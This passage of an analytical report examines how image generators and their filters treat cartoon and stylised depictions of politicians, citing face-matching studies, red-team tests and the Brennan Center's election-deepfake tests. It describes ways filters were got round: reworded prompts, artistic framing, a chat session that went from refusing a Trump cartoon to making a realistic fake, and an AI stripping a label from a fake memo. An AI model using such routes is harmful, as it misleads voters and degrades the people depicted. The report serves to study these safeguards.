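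Real embeddings have no separate number for style, and exaggeration causes more trouble for real software than it does in the example. If the average face is at (0, 0, 0), a caricature of Anna with k at 1.5 and no change of style is (1.5, 0, 0). It points in the same direction as her photograph, so it scores a perfect 1. In practice, exaggeration disrupts the alignment of the picture. *WebCaricature* (Huo, Li and colleagues, 2017) shows that when software puts a caricature's eyes in the standard position, the nose and mouth can end up in the wrong places.

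Matchers also seem to use different information from people. *MYSTIQUE* (2026), a paper on transferring faces between images, notes that cosine similarity between face embeddings changes little with face shape. The drawings in the 1987 experiment contained little besides shape. A matcher may therefore miss much of what lets people recognise a line caricature, though this is an inference from two separate findings.

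### How matchers perform on stylised faces

Huo and colleagues built the WebCaricature benchmark from 6,042 caricatures and 5,974 photographs of 252 celebrities. Their best system combined a network trained on photographs with an extra step that learned to reduce the differences between drawings and photographs. With the threshold set to accept 1% of pairs showing different people, the system accepted 65.8% of pairs showing the same person, and at 0.1% it accepted only 39.1%. Given one caricature and a set of photographs, one for each of about 126 people, it ranked the right person first about 55% of the time. Matchers have improved a great deal since then.

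Yun and colleagues' tests closely resemble the invented example. They showed volunteers a portrait photograph beside a stylised picture, in styles such as watercolour and anime, and asked whether both showed the same person. They kept only the pairs that the volunteers had judged correctly and balanced the set so that half were genuine. In the hardest test, which used image generators and styles new to their own model, ArcFace scored genuine pairs higher than false pairs about 87% of the time. Yet its accuracy at a threshold of 0.5 was 50%, which is what rejecting every pair would achieve. Nearly all the genuine pairs probably scored below the threshold, even though they usually scored higher than the false pairs.

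The test does not show that people are always right, because the selection of pairs guaranteed them a perfect score. In a related experiment, volunteers also recognised fewer faces as the styling grew stronger, and their accuracy fell at different rates depending on the style and the software. These volunteers were comparing strangers' faces, and people would probably do better with a politician they see every week.

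Researchers have tried to adapt face matchers to such pictures. *Stylized-Face* (Peng, Xu and colleagues, 2025) presents 4.6 million stylised images of 62,000 people, assembled partly to help detect infringements of portrait rights. Training on these images increased the share of same-person pairs accepted at a strict threshold by 15.9%. Yun and colleagues adapted CLIP, a model trained on images and text, so that its scores agreed better with human judgements. In their hardest test, it reached 71% accuracy at the threshold where ArcFace reached 50%.

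In November 2026, Dai and colleagues compared several approaches on anime portraits made from photographs of 50 people. They added a small module partway through ArcFace that estimates how far the styling has shifted a face and corrects for it, much like removing the third number in the invented example. The two right-hand columns show the share of genuine pairs each matcher accepted with its threshold set on ordinary photographs to let in one false pair in 10,000.

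| Matcher | Right person ranked first | Genuine pairs accepted | Genuine pairs accepted, other generators |
|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace | 94.9% | 75.5% | 52.3% |
| ArcFace retrained on anime portraits | 97.2% | 77.9% | 32.3% |
| StyleID | 96.3% | 37.5% | 25.1% |
| ArcFace with AIFR's correction | 96.8% | 92.5% | 60.2% |

Every matcher was good at choosing the right person from the 50 candidates. That ability is of limited use in an output check, because most generated pictures show nobody on a list of public figures, and the check must be able to return no match. This requires a strict threshold for accepting a match. If a company compared each picture with 10,000 public figures and wrongly accepted one in 10,000 non-matching pairs, it would expect about one false match per picture.

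Retraining ArcFace helped only slightly with the kind of portrait it was retrained on, and made it much worse with portraits from other generators. StyleID's poor result is surprising because it did well in Yun and colleagues' own tests. Those tests used looser settings and different images, so its advantage over ArcFace may not hold in a filter that must keep false matches very rare. Even the corrected ArcFace missed about 40% of pairs showing the same person when the portraits came from unfamiliar generators. Those generators were designed to preserve a person's face. A toy-brick head keeps far less of it, so a face matcher would probably do worse on toy-brick images.

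### OpenAI's test for photorealistic people

The classifier that OpenAI introduced in 2025 for uploaded pictures has a much simpler task than face matching. It only sorts pictures into photographs of adults, photographs of children and everything else. OpenAI adapted it from a classifier that detected under-18s for the video generator Sora. If a picture contains both an adult and a child, the correct label is "photorealistic child", and OpenAI tuned the classifier to choose that label in doubtful cases too.

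OpenAI's published rates imply that the classifier missed only about 20 of the 2,033 test images with a photorealistic person. It also wrongly flagged about 210 of the roughly 2,000 other images, which implies that it mistook around one in ten non-photorealistic pictures for photographs.

It was less accurate about age. It found 97% of the photorealistic children but correctly labelled only 77.6% of the photorealistic adults. At launch, OpenAI did not allow edits to photographs of children, so a user who uploaded a picture of a youthful-looking minister could have been refused because the minister was mislabelled as a child, not because the minister was famous.

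The labels don't identify anyone, so a photograph of a president belongs under the same label as a photograph of the user's uncle. The classifier's 99% detection rate is therefore no evidence that OpenAI's safeguards can recognise public figures, in photographs or in cartoons.

### Identifying a person without the face

An output check that uses a reasoning model can draw on other evidence. OpenAI's monitor, the model that runs its output check, also receives the user's request. OpenAI does not explain how the monitor identifies people in a picture, and other companies do not publish how their checks do this either. The following account of the monitor's likely methods is therefore inference.

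In the toy-brick arrest, the most useful evidence is probably the name in the user's request. If the user gave only a description, the monitor could still use a nameplate on a lectern, a caption, a flag, the colour of a tie, or a building that readers associate with one office. Each clue may fit many people, but together they can leave one plausible candidate. A change of style affects these clues much less than it affects a face, since a nameplate, for example, is as legible in plastic as in a photograph.

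Multimodal models, which process both images and text, can identify people from context. In *Mandela-Bench*, Bao, Gao and colleagues (2026) took famous pictures of public figures, replaced each figure's face with an artificial one, and asked models who was shown. Depending on the model, up to 72.7% of responses still named the original person. In one example, a model correctly answered that the new face was not John F. Kennedy's when given the face alone, but identified Kennedy when given the whole photograph.

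Those pictures were already famous, so the models may have memorised them, which they could not do with a newly generated toy-brick scene. The results also show that context can mislead. A monitor that relies on setting and clothes could block a picture of an invented president because the desk and flags suggest a real one. Face matching tends to make the opposite error with stylised pictures, missing real people.

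Multimodal models can also be good at recognising politicians in ordinary political images. In *Seeing Candidates at Scale*, Achmann-Denkler, Haim and Wolff (2026) asked a May 2024 version of GPT-4o to find the leading candidates in Instagram posts and stories from Germany's 2021 election. In stories it scored 0.89 on a scale where 1 means no missed or mistaken identifications, and it outperformed FaceNet512, a conventional face matcher. Campaign images often include names and slogans, so context may explain some of that success. The study did not test cartoons as a separate category.

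A company could combine both methods, using a face matcher for photographs and a reasoning model for everything else. According to Dai and colleagues, Meta has reported comparing faces in suspected scam advertisements with public figures' profile pictures, so large companies do use galleries of known faces for screening. There is no public evidence that OpenAI's monitor uses such a gallery. If the monitor blocks the toy-brick arrest, it may have relied only on the politician's name in the request, so the refusal would not show that it could recognise the plastic figure.

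## What tests have found about stylised requests

Researchers, journalists and campaign groups have tested how image generators respond to requests for pictures of politicians. Most wanted to know how easily someone could make a convincing fake, so they asked for photographs or counted only realistic pictures as failures. No published test appears to have requested the same scenes in photographic and stylised form and compared the results, so how style affects the results is unknown for every major product. The direct evidence about cartoons comes from a few trials by journalists and users. The larger tests still show how readily generators depict real politicians and how much refusals vary for reasons unrelated to style.

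### Tests of photographic fakes

In March 2024 the non-profit Center for Countering Digital Hate published a test of Midjourney, ChatGPT Plus, Microsoft's Image Creator and DreamStudio. Its researchers wrote 40 prompts about that year's US presidential election. Half concerned voting, and half placed Joe Biden or Donald Trump in compromising situations. They ran every prompt on all four generators, first as written and then with changes meant to get around the safeguards. Of the 160 runs, 41% produced what the group classed as election disinformation.

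A picture counted as a safeguard failure only if it matched the basic intention of the prompt, at least two researchers agreed that it looked realistic and had no obvious errors, and at least two agreed that it could mislead people. A cartoon of Trump in a jail cell could hardly have met these criteria, even if everyone recognised him, so the results would not have distinguished it from a refusal.

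This scoring rule lowered the failure rate of DreamStudio, which rarely refused a request, because the researchers found errors in its pictures and judged them unrealistic. It failed in 35% of runs, compared with 65% for Midjourney. ChatGPT Plus had the lowest failure rate, at 28%. In the first round it produced just two pictures, and both counted in its favour because neither was photorealistic.

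On the prompts about Biden and Trump, ChatGPT Plus and Image Creator produced no misleading pictures, while Midjourney did so in 65% of runs. If someone repeated those prompts with toy-brick scenes and kept the same scoring, nearly every toy-brick picture would be scored as not misleading because it looked unrealistic. Midjourney's style difference would then be close to −65 percentage points (0 minus 65), even if it drew every scene exactly as requested. The scoring was reasonable for a study of convincing fakes, but it cannot measure how a generator treats cartoons.

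For *Evaluating Text-to-Image Platforms’ Content Moderation During the 2024 US Presidential Election* (2025), Greene, Norton and Shapiro wanted prompts closer to everyday political news. They collected headlines from 31 news sites, some with a good reputation for accuracy and some with a poor one, and chose 200 about eight leading politicians. GPT-4o wrote a picture description for each headline and then a reworded version, which gave 400 prompts. Its instructions required each description to begin with "a photograph".

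They sent all 400 prompts to three platforms every week for 18 weeks, from August to the end of November 2024. The platforms were OpenAI's DALL·E 3, Stability AI's Stable Image Core and StarryAI, a service with an artistic focus. Each received 7,200 requests. OpenAI blocked 17.0% of them, Stability AI 14.8%, and StarryAI none.

OpenAI and Stability AI had similar rates but handled prompts very differently. OpenAI rewrote the prompts it did not block, and only 1% of the rewritten prompts still contained a politician's name, usually because "Vance" had become a first name. Most DALL·E 3 users would therefore have received a picture of an unnamed politician. Greene and colleagues found no sign that the other two platforms removed names. Anyone who tests stylised requests also has to look at the pictures, because a generator can accept a request for a cartoon of a senator and return a cartoon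 of a generic person.

A low blocking rate isn't necessarily a bad result in this study, because many of the prompts described ordinary events that a provider might be willing to illustrate, such as a candidate campaigning or giving a speech. Greene and colleagues also cite OpenAI's report that it rejected more than 250,000 requests for pictures of the candidates on the two main tickets in the month before the election. Without the total number of such requests, that figure can't be turned into a refusal rate for photographs or for cartoons.

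### Refusals that change when the style does not

Stability AI blocked almost none of the prompts until late October 2024, two weeks before the election, when its blocking rate rose to about 64%, about 85 times the previous week's rate. It was then blocking 96% of prompts about people on the presidential tickets and 31.5% of those about other politicians. The increase lasted until two weeks after the election, and Greene and colleagues found no clear policy change to explain it.

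Timing alone could therefore have produced a false result about style. Someone who tested cartoons in September and photographs in the last week of October might have concluded that Stability AI was far more lenient with cartoons. Reversing the order would have produced the opposite result.

OpenAI's weekly rate was steadier, generally between 15% and 20%, but OpenAI blocked different prompts from week to week. Across the three platforms, only three prompts were blocked every time. Two came from headlines that mentioned sex or sexual harassment, and the third came from a headline about a supposed coup. This suggests that particular words triggered those blocks more than the politicians did, though three cases are too few to be sure.

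Small changes of wording also affected decisions. Both versions of each prompt described the same people in the same scene and asked for a photograph. Stability AI gave the same decision on both versions 96% of the time, but when OpenAI blocked one version, it blocked the other only about a quarter of the time. With the overall blocking rate of 17%, this implies that very roughly a quarter of all pairs received different decisions (0.17 × 0.75 is about 0.13, which is doubled because either version could be the blocked one).

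A single pair of requests is therefore weak evidence about how style affects refusals. If a journalist asks for a photograph and then a cartoon, and the generator refuses only one, wording or chance may explain the refusal. OpenAI has since replaced DALL·E 3 and its checks. The newer checks may be more consistent, but nobody has published a similar long-running test of them.

### Which people and scenes generators accept

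In a test that CJR reported in 2025, the Tow Center asked six image and video generators to show fifteen politicians, technology leaders and other famous people at a protest, a fairly harmless scene. Grok, xAI's chatbot, accepted all fifteen. Meta AI refused only Taylor Swift. ChatGPT accepted about half, including JD Vance, Kamala Harris and all the candidates for mayor of New York. Sora depicted a person only if the user tagged that person's cameo.

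ChatGPT's result is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's policy at the time, which allowed pictures of adult public figures unless they had opted out. Some of the people ChatGPT refused to depict may have opted out. The chat model may also have refused requests the policy allowed because protests are politically sensitive. The Tow Center's results do not distinguish between these explanations. They are also not split by style, so they do not show whether ChatGPT would have drawn the same people as cartoons.

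Other tests asked for scenes that could do more damage. Chomnalez and Rubinson gave Google's Nano Banana Pro 30 false claims to illustrate, and it produced a picture for each on the first attempt, but only nine of the claims involved public figures. Even if those nine had been chosen at random, nine successes out of nine would be compatible with a true success rate as low as 66%, using a 95% confidence interval.

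Their standard for failure was broader than that of the Center for Countering Digital Hate. It included pictures that did not resemble camera footage, such as a graph about measles and cancer and a fake social media post, which could mislead because they looked like authentic documents. A stylised likeness inside a convincing newspaper page can deceive in a similar way, since readers may know that it is a drawing and still believe that the newspaper printed it.

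Nano Banana Pro also added real people not named in the prompts. A request for a news broadcast produced a picture of the presenter Nicolle Wallace, and a request about a restaurant chain produced a post under the name of the chain's chief executive. The published request for the broadcast did not specify photorealism, so the realistic style seems to have come from the generator. Checking the prompt for famous names would not have prevented the picture of Wallace.

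NewsGuard, which ran the Nano Banana Pro test, had earlier tested three other generators with 20 prompts based on false news stories. Grok produced pictures that could support the false story in 16 cases, Midjourney in nine and OpenAI's DALL·E in two. According to NewsGuard's *Le nouveau générateur d’images d’OpenAI produit des images relayant des infox* (October 2026), OpenAI's new generator produced pictures spreading false claims about US midterm candidates in 80% of cases.

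The rise from 10% to 80% is consistent with OpenAI's 2025 decision to allow pictures of public figures. Part of the rise may come from different prompts, since the later test covered election candidates and the earlier one covered major news stories. The single 80% rate also does not show how cartoons compare with photographs.

| Test | Requests | Treatment of style | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|
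| Center for Countering Digital Hate, March 2024 | 40 prompts on four generators | Only realistic pictures counted as failures | Failures in 41% of runs |
| Greene and colleagues, August to November 2024 | 400 prompts on three platforms, weekly for 18 weeks | All prompts asked for photographs | 17.0%, 14.8% and 0% blocked |
| CJR, October 2025 | Fifteen people at a protest, six generators | No separate results by style | From all fifteen accepted to none without a cameo |
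| Chomnalez and Rubinson, December 2025 | 30 false claims, one generator | No separate results by style | 30 of 30 produced |
| NewsGuard, October 2026 | False claims about midterm candidates, one generator | One overall rate | 80% produced |

### Trials with cartoons

In spring 2025, days after OpenAI launched its GPT-4o image generator, a reporter asked ChatGPT for a cartoon of Donald Trump. According to GZERO Media's *What we learned from a week of AI-generated cartoons*, ChatGPT refused, saying it could not create images of real people, including public figures, but offered to make "a fictional or stylized character inspired by a certain persona". By the end of the session, it had produced a recognisable cartoon of Trump and a realistic picture of him falling down steps.

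The first refusal looks like a mistake, since OpenAI had just started allowing pictures of adult public figures in any style. Trump might have opted out, but ChatGPT's explanation applied to all real people and did not mention an opt-out.

ChatGPT's offer also relied on a distinction that viewers may not notice. If they recognise a character as Trump, it is a likeness of Trump, whatever the user and the chatbot call it. A safeguard that forbids the name but allows an obvious double protects the person very little. The realistic picture carries a greater risk of deception, because a fake injury to a president could pass as news. Treating the cartoon as a safer alternative did not keep the session away from realistic images.

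The trial cannot show whether ChatGPT was stricter or more lenient with cartoons than with photographs. The reporter did not describe a matching request for a photograph of Trump at the start, and rates cannot be estimated from a single session. DALL·E 3's decisions often changed between two wordings of one prompt, so a second attempt might well have gone differently.

Adobe's Firefly refused wallander's request for an emoji with Trump's hair, and in 2023 ChatGPT removed LeBron James's name from a request for a digital painting. Both systems at first refused or avoided the stylised likeness, which is weak evidence that asking for a cartoon doesn't always defeat a filter. The evidence is weak because users are more likely to complain about a silly refusal than to report that a cartoon arrived as expected, and because OpenAI chose the painting as an example of its safeguards working.

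*ChatGPT’s Election-Related Anti-Deepfake Measures Are Intriguing, but Incomplete* (Pearl, 2026) describes a journalist's test in which ChatGPT and Gemini were asked for a realistic scene of election fraud. ChatGPT's safeguard at first produced a cartoon instead, while Gemini refused. This suggests that OpenAI sees cartoons as a way to reduce deception, but the scene included no public figure, so the test doesn't show how either system protects a real person's likeness.

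There is even less evidence for video. The Tow Center's test of Sora did not report cartoon requests separately. CJR also reports that Reality Defender, a company that detects AI-generated media, used more sophisticated methods to make deepfakes on Sora within a day of its release, but those were meant to look real. Gavin Newsom, the governor of California, posted AI videos of an oafish, cartoonish JD Vance that autumn, and the pro-Iran toy-brick films followed in 2026. These videos show that people can make such depictions with some tool, but calculating a failure rate would also require knowing how many requests a generator refused.

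### Benchmarks that treat satire as a risk

Academic researchers often compare image models using a benchmark, a fixed set of prompts. *T2I-RiskyPrompt* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) introduced one with 6,432 prompts, sorted into 14 kinds of risk drawn from the usage policies of seven companies and platforms. The two political categories are "political figures" and "political metaphor", and the most frequent keywords in the second include "caricature" and "satire".

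Zhang and colleagues included politically sensitive pictures in their benchmark because they provoke public controversy. But political cartoons are often meant to provoke controversy, and many providers allow such cartoons. A generator that draws a permitted caricature can get a worse score than one that refuses. A company that trained its filters to do well on the benchmark might wrongly refuse more satire without protecting anyone from deception.

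For the benchmark, Zhang and colleagues generated two pictures from each prompt and counted the prompt as successful if their detector found the intended risky content in at least one. Averaged across eight open-source models, the success rate was 91.0% for the political figures category and 88.5% for the political metaphor category. The rate for metaphor was lower in six of the models, by up to 7.8 percentage points, but 8.0 points higher in Janus-Pro.

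That average gap of 2.5 points cannot be attributed to style, because the prompts in the two categories are not matched and a political metaphor need not show a real person. The figures also describe what the models could draw without the prompt and output checks of a commercial service. Zhang and colleagues had discarded prompts that failed to produce risky pictures on two of the eight models, which helps explain why the rates are so high.

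The researchers also tested ways of changing a model to stop it producing unwanted content. Two of these reduced the political success rate of Stable Diffusion 1.4 from 91.4% to 23.9% and 20.1%. The starting rate is the same as that model's rate for political figures, so the test probably left out political metaphor. It is unclear whether removing a politician from a model also prevents recognisable caricatures, which the model might still produce if it can draw the hair, the clothes and the setting.

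Copyright tests use the word "cartoon" differently. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (2026) measures how often generators refuse requests for different kinds of protected subject, and it puts real-life celebrities in a separate category from comic, cartoon and manga characters. The cartoon category covers fictional characters that someone owns. A high refusal rate in that category would suggest that a generator protects studios' characters, but it would be weak evidence of whether the generator will draw a real politician as a cartoon.

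In *Low-Effort Jailbreak Attacks Against Text-to-Image Safety Filters*, Mustafa, Ye and colleagues (2026) found that artistic framing succeeded in roughly 60% to 69% of attempts to generate unsafe content across four systems. These figures are for unsafe content in general, not cartoons of public figures.

### OpenAI's own failure rates

Companies can test their safeguards with far more prompts than journalists can, and they know what their own rules allow. OpenAI's September 2026 system card gives results for two categories that could include stylised likenesses, "Political" and "Other". ChatGPT Images 2.5 has two models, Sunburst and Flare, which succeed Images 2.0.

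| Category | Model | Safe picture produced | Request or picture blocked | Forbidden picture shown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Political | Sunburst | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% |
| Political | Flare | 90.8% | 8.5% | 0.71% |
| Political | Images 2.0 | 89.4% | 9.6% | 1.06% |
| Other | Sunburst | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% |
| Other | Flare | 77.9% | 20.6% | 1.53% |
| Other | Images 2.0 | 72.3% | 25.6% | 2.08% |

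Neither category has separate results for photographs and stylised pictures. Even the overall political rates, though given to two decimal places, are not that precise. Sunburst had one apparent failure in 282 prompts, which is compatible with a true failure rate several times higher.

A 95% interval gives a range of true rates that are reasonably compatible with the result. Its upper end is the rate at which a test of 282 prompts would produce one failure or none only 2.5% of the time. If p is that rate, then

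(1 − p)²⁸² + 282p(1 − p)²⁸¹ = 0.025.

The interval runs from about 0.01% to 2.0%. For Images 2.0, with what appear to be three failures in the same number of prompts, it runs from about 0.2% to 3.1%. These calculations use OpenAI's rounded percentages and assume that the prompts resemble independent draws from a larger set of difficult political requests.

The result is even weaker evidence of how well the checks catch forbidden pictures, because about 255 of the 282 prompts produced pictures that OpenAI's automated grader rated safe. Of the remaining 27, the checks stopped 26 and missed one. That is a miss rate of 3.7%, but the 95% confidence interval extends to about 19%. If only a few of the 27 involved cartoons, a separate rate for cartoons would be almost meaningless.

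The "Other" category is larger, with about 915 prompts. Its rates are consistent with 15 failures for Sunburst, 14 for Flare and 19 for Images 2.0. But depictions of real people are only one of several subjects in the category, so the rates don't show how often each model failed on them. If 100 of the prompts asked for compromising pictures of real people, for example, Sunburst's failure rate on those prompts could be anywhere from 0% to 15%.

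OpenAI reported political failure rates of around 1% or less, and NewsGuard reported 80% the following month, but they used different prompts and defined failure differently. NewsGuard counted pictures that spread false claims about candidates, while OpenAI counted only those that broke its own policy, so OpenAI's grader could rate a picture safe when NewsGuard would count it as a failure. According to Pearl, the October retest by Ahmed and Doyle, which used other prompts, found much better protection against election disinformation at OpenAI and little or no progress elsewhere.

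Any failure rate for stylised pictures would also depend on OpenAI's rule about them. If the company relaxed its rule on cartoons, its published failure rate could fall even if its generator kept drawing the same pictures.

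## Drawing a cartoon instead of refusing

Journalists requested cartoons of politicians to test whether a filter would block them, but some companies use cartoon styles as a safeguard. When a user asks for a photograph of a politician, or of an event that never happened, their tools return a drawing instead of refusing.

### Stability AI's automatic cartoons

Stability AI's *Why are my generated images defaulting to cartoon style?*, an undated help page, describes one such system. When the system detects with moderate confidence that a request is for a public figure, it changes the request to ask for a stylised picture. Stability AI wants to prevent photorealistic images of public figures but keep their "recognizable features", so a user who asks for a senator gets a drawing of that senator. Requests for a particular artist's style often produce cartoons too.

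Stability AI explains only what happens at moderate confidence. Presumably the system draws the picture as requested when confidence is low and refuses when it is high.

A cartoon is a sensible middle option when a request is ambiguous. Suppose a user asks for a photograph of "Boris at a lectern". Boris could be the former British prime minister or the user's colleague. The table gives an invented penalty for each outcome.

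| Response | User meant the politician | User meant the colleague |
|---|---|---|
| Photograph | 10 | 0 |
| Cartoon | 2 | 1 |
| Refusal | 0 | 3 |

If p is the probability that the user meant the politician, the expected loss is 10p for a photograph, 2p + (1 − p) = 1 + p for a cartoon, and 3(1 − p) for a refusal. The photograph has the lowest expected loss when p is below 1/9 (about 11%), the cartoon when p is between 1/9 and 50%, and the refusal when p is above 50%.

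The result depends heavily on the penalty of 2 for a cartoon of the politician. If that penalty were 0, a cartoon would be better than a refusal even if the system's confidence were 99%. A company that refuses when suspicion is high must therefore think that cartoons of politicians do some harm, or doubt that its generator will reliably draw a cartoon. A company that values satire would also assign a penalty to refusing to depict the politician, which would widen the range in which a cartoon is best.

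There is little outside evidence about Stability AI's system. In Greene and colleagues' 2024 test, the system's blocking rate jumped two weeks before the election even though the prompts stayed the same, so confidence about identity probably didn't determine those refusals.

### The Brennan Center's tests

The Brennan Center for Justice, a policy institute at New York University's law school, found that requests about election fraud also led ChatGPT to draw cartoons, regardless of who was in the picture.

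The centre's researchers ran their main study between February and August 2026, ahead of the US midterm elections. *LLMs Are Still Making Election Deepfakes Just Days Before the US Midterms* (Ahmed, 2026) reports that all six chatbots the researchers tested declined to endorse false claims about elections in text. The safeguards on images, video and audio were much weaker, and every tool produced convincing fakes. The fake images included a person stuffing a stack of mail ballots into a drop box and a memo on federal letterhead reporting millions of ineligible voters. The prompts concerned invented events and documents more than named people, so the results are weak evidence of how the tools treat a politician's likeness.

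When Ahmed and Doyle repeated the image prompts in October, ChatGPT consistently answered those about election fraud with cartoons, though it had occasionally made realistic fakes in the first round. Two of the six generators made convincing fakes easier to create, and the rest changed little, according to EconoTimes' *Brennan Center Finds Only One Company Improved Election Safeguards* (2026). Meta AI produced a fake executive order on mail voting, with some garbled text, that it had refused to make in April. Gemini's pictures became more realistic and lost their visible watermark but kept an invisible one.

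ChatGPT's two speeds still handled one request differently. In the first round, the slower version declined to make a fake Homeland Security memo, offered to add a watermark labeling it fictional, and refused to remove the watermark, while the fast version removed it when asked. In October, the fast version drew a cartoon of the memo and the slower version refused outright. Ahmed considers the gap closed, which is fair if the aim is to keep people from getting a usable forgery. But OpenAI had trained its thinking mode to substitute harmless pictures, so the cartoon would have been less surprising from the slower version.

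"Consistently" doesn't give a rate, so one in every fifty attempts could still have produced a realistic fake. OpenAI's generator also may not draw cartoons for other election topics. It was still making realistic pictures in NewsGuard's October test of false claims about candidates, unless many of the pictures in that test were cartoons.

### Apple's Image Playground

Apple once applied the same idea to a whole product, Image Playground, an image generator for its phones, tablets and computers. It launched with animation, illustration and sketch styles but no photographic one. In The Decoder's *Apple Intelligence keeps AI-generated images playful to avoid deepfake risks*, John Giannandrea, who led the company's AI strategy, said Apple did not want to make deepfakes easy. Craig Federighi, its head of software, wanted "no confusion" about whether the pictures were real. 9to5Mac noted that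 a cartoon style remains visible in a screenshot, whereas labels stored in a file's metadata are lost.

Apple has since dropped the limit. It had already added ChatGPT's image generation in iOS 26, which let users get realistic pictures from another company's model, AppleInsider reported. In June 2026 Apple (2026) announced that Image Playground itself would make photorealistic images, starting that autumn. Apple did not revisit the worry about deepfakes in the announcement, though Giannandrea had ruled out realism only for "the first version". Every generated image now carries a SynthID watermark, which software can detect but viewers cannot see. Other developers can build the realistic generator into their own apps, according to MacRumors' *Apple Revamps Image Playground With Photorealistic Generation and New Editing Tools* (2026).

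Apple's current guide, *Create original images with Image Playground on Mac*, lists "Any Style" alongside the three drawn styles and says users can add up to three people from their photo library. Apple recommends realistic images for users aged 18 and over. MacRumors' *Everything You Need to Know About Image Playground* explains that the app cannot depict Taylor Swift from her name alone but will work from an imported photo. Anyone with a photograph of a head of government can therefore probably make a realistic picture of them. The MacRumors guide also lists bans on national flags and other political subjects, but that passage seems to describe the first release.

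Apple's old limit prevented users from making realistic pictures of their dogs as well as of politicians. Stability AI and OpenAI draw cartoons only for suspicious requests, which restricts ordinary users less, but such a system can miss some of those requests. Apple's generator did not need to recognise a politician or a fraud scene to avoid making a realistic picture of one.

### Does a cartoon remove the harm?

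The argument for drawing a cartoon is that fake pictures do harm because people take them as evidence, and nobody takes a cartoon as evidence. A cartoon should therefore avoid the harm while still giving the user a picture.

The claim about harm fits the Brennan Center's prompts well. The person at the drop box is invented and has no reputation to lose, so the damage comes from viewers believing that the fraud happened. That belief can also harm real people. Lawrence Norden, who co-wrote the centre's August brief, told Hendrix (2026), in *How AI Is Reshaping Election Information Ahead of the 2026 US Midterms*, that election officials increasingly face threats of violence because of misinformation, some of it supported by AI. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *Fake Image Factories* also described the danger as images that could support false claims.

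False evidence can also harm candidates. On 20 October 2026, the day after early voting began in Texas, a video appeared online falsely accusing the Senate nominee James Talarico of misconduct. The Council on Foreign Relations' *AI Chatbots Could Lend Influence Campaigns New Credibility* describes it as Russia-linked and likely AI-generated, and reports that Google's and Microsoft's AI tools repeated its falsehoods. A cartoon could have made the same accusation, but it would not have looked like proof. However, a picture of a named person can humiliate them without fooling anybody, so the argument for drawing a cartoon instead of refusing is stronger for the anonymous ballot-stuffer than for a toy-brick scene of a politician being arrested.

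According to BGR, Federighi believes that people see photographs as "indicative of reality". That is a sensible judgement about photographs, but it doesn't show that people never treat drawings as evidence. Some drawings serve as records. Courts that ban cameras often admit artists, and newspapers print their sketches to show what happened at the hearing. A generated pencil sketch of a senator in the dock could mislead readers in a way that a toy-brick version would not. A system that treats every non-photographic style as safe would miss this difference.

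The format around a picture can also make it credible. Researchers at CORRECTIV, a German newsroom, asked four chatbots for fake news posts that attributed made-up claims to real broadcasters. According to Notebookcheck's *ChatGPT and Gemini built fake news graphics, only Meta AI refused*, ChatGPT produced almost all of them, and Gemini faked the New York Times and the BBC. Copilot complied but added a visible AI label. The logo and layout make such a post persuasive, and they would remain if the generator drew only the politician as a cartoon. ChatGPT's cartoon of the Homeland Security memo probably avoided this problem because the document itself was drawn as a cartoon.

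Stylising an image also doesn't correct false statements in it. A cartoon ballot box captioned with the wrong polling date could cause someone to miss the vote as easily as a photograph with the same caption.

Viewers who recognise a cartoon as invented need no software to do so, whereas hidden watermarks need software to detect them. The Brennan Center's researchers showed chatbots their fake images, audio and video and asked whether the material was authentic. Most chatbots answered incorrectly, even about images they had generated themselves. California's AI Transparency Act then took effect, requiring companies to supply free detection tools and data about an image's origin, but the chatbots still failed to spot AI-generated images in a follow-up test.

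No one knows how much harm the cartoons prevent. The tests recorded what the generators produced but, as EconoTimes points out, did not measure how many voters saw such material or whether it affected their choices.

### Objections and replies

One objection is that a cartoon can still degrade the person in it. Stability AI deliberately keeps public figures recognisable, so if its system only changed the style, a request for a humiliating photograph would produce a humiliating cartoon. A company can reply that it would refuse such a scene in any style, and that it offers cartoons only where realism is the sole problem. That is a good answer if the check on the scene works, but if the check misses a degrading request, the result will still be a degrading cartoon.

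Users may also not know that the system changed their request. A teacher who asks for a realistic portrait of a president and receives a cartoon might conclude that the generator draws badly, then waste several more attempts. Stability AI has a help page to explain its cartoons. Developers can easily fix this by adding a note beside the picture explaining that the system changed the style and why. The note might help someone trying to evade the safeguard, but only a little, since they can already see that they did not get what they asked for. Image Playground's original menu avoided the problem by showing users the available styles before they began.

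Ahmed praises ChatGPT's cartoons but criticises generators that quietly leave out the incriminating detail and deliver the rest. Both responses are substitutions, but a cartoon is easier to notice because it changes the look of the whole picture. A user can miss an omitted detail, and someone else could add it to the realistic scene that remains.

In one of the Brennan Center's tests, researchers asked a tool from Runway, an AI image and video company, for a picture of someone tampering with mail ballots. The tool made the scene but replaced the ballots with ordinary mail. When the researchers gave that picture to Gemini, it put the ballots back. Ahmed concludes that a change anyone can reverse is a weak barrier, and that an outright refusal may sometimes be better.

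The Brennan Center's example involved ballots, not a cartoon, so it is only indirect evidence about style. Runway's picture was already realistic and needed one small change, while turning a cartoon into a convincing photograph means replacing nearly everything in it. Current generators may do that easily, since changing a picture's style is an ordinary editing feature.

A refusal does not stop people from using another tool either. Every tool in the Brennan Center's first round produced convincing fakes, so someone refused by one company could have started again with another. The cartoon is worse than a refusal only if it helps the second tool do something it would otherwise have refused or done badly. For a famous politician it probably adds little, because the second tool is likely to be able to reproduce the face without it. It could matter more if the second company's filter were more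 likely to allow an edit to an innocent-looking drawing than the same scene described in words. That company would then need to judge the finished picture as strictly as one made from scratch.

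## Harms that remain when nobody is deceived

Returning a cartoon instead of a photograph reduces the risk that someone will mistake an invented event for a real one. But pictures of real people can cause several other harms, and most require only that viewers recognise the person.

### Which harms need a realistic picture

Bariach, Hogan and McBride (2024), in *Towards a Harms Taxonomy of AI Likeness Generation*, sort the harms of AI-made likenesses into seven groups, only one of which is misinformation. They also distinguish what a picture literally shows from what it implies about its subject. A fake photograph of police arresting Donald Trump literally shows a man among officers, and viewers need to know something about his legal troubles to see why it might damage him. A toy-brick version shows plastic figures but has the same implication. Most of their examples are photorealistic, so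 applying the distinction to cartoons extends their argument.

The table uses a different division, chosen to separate the harms that depend on realism from those that don't.

| Harm | What it depends on | Does it need photorealism? |
|---|---|---|
| Deception | Viewers form a false belief | Usually for fake evidence; not for false claims in words |
| Sexual degradation | Someone puts an identifiable person in a sexual scene without consent | No |
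| Humiliation | Other people see the person made ridiculous or powerless | No |
| Incitement or threat | Viewers take the picture as encouragement or warning of violence | No |
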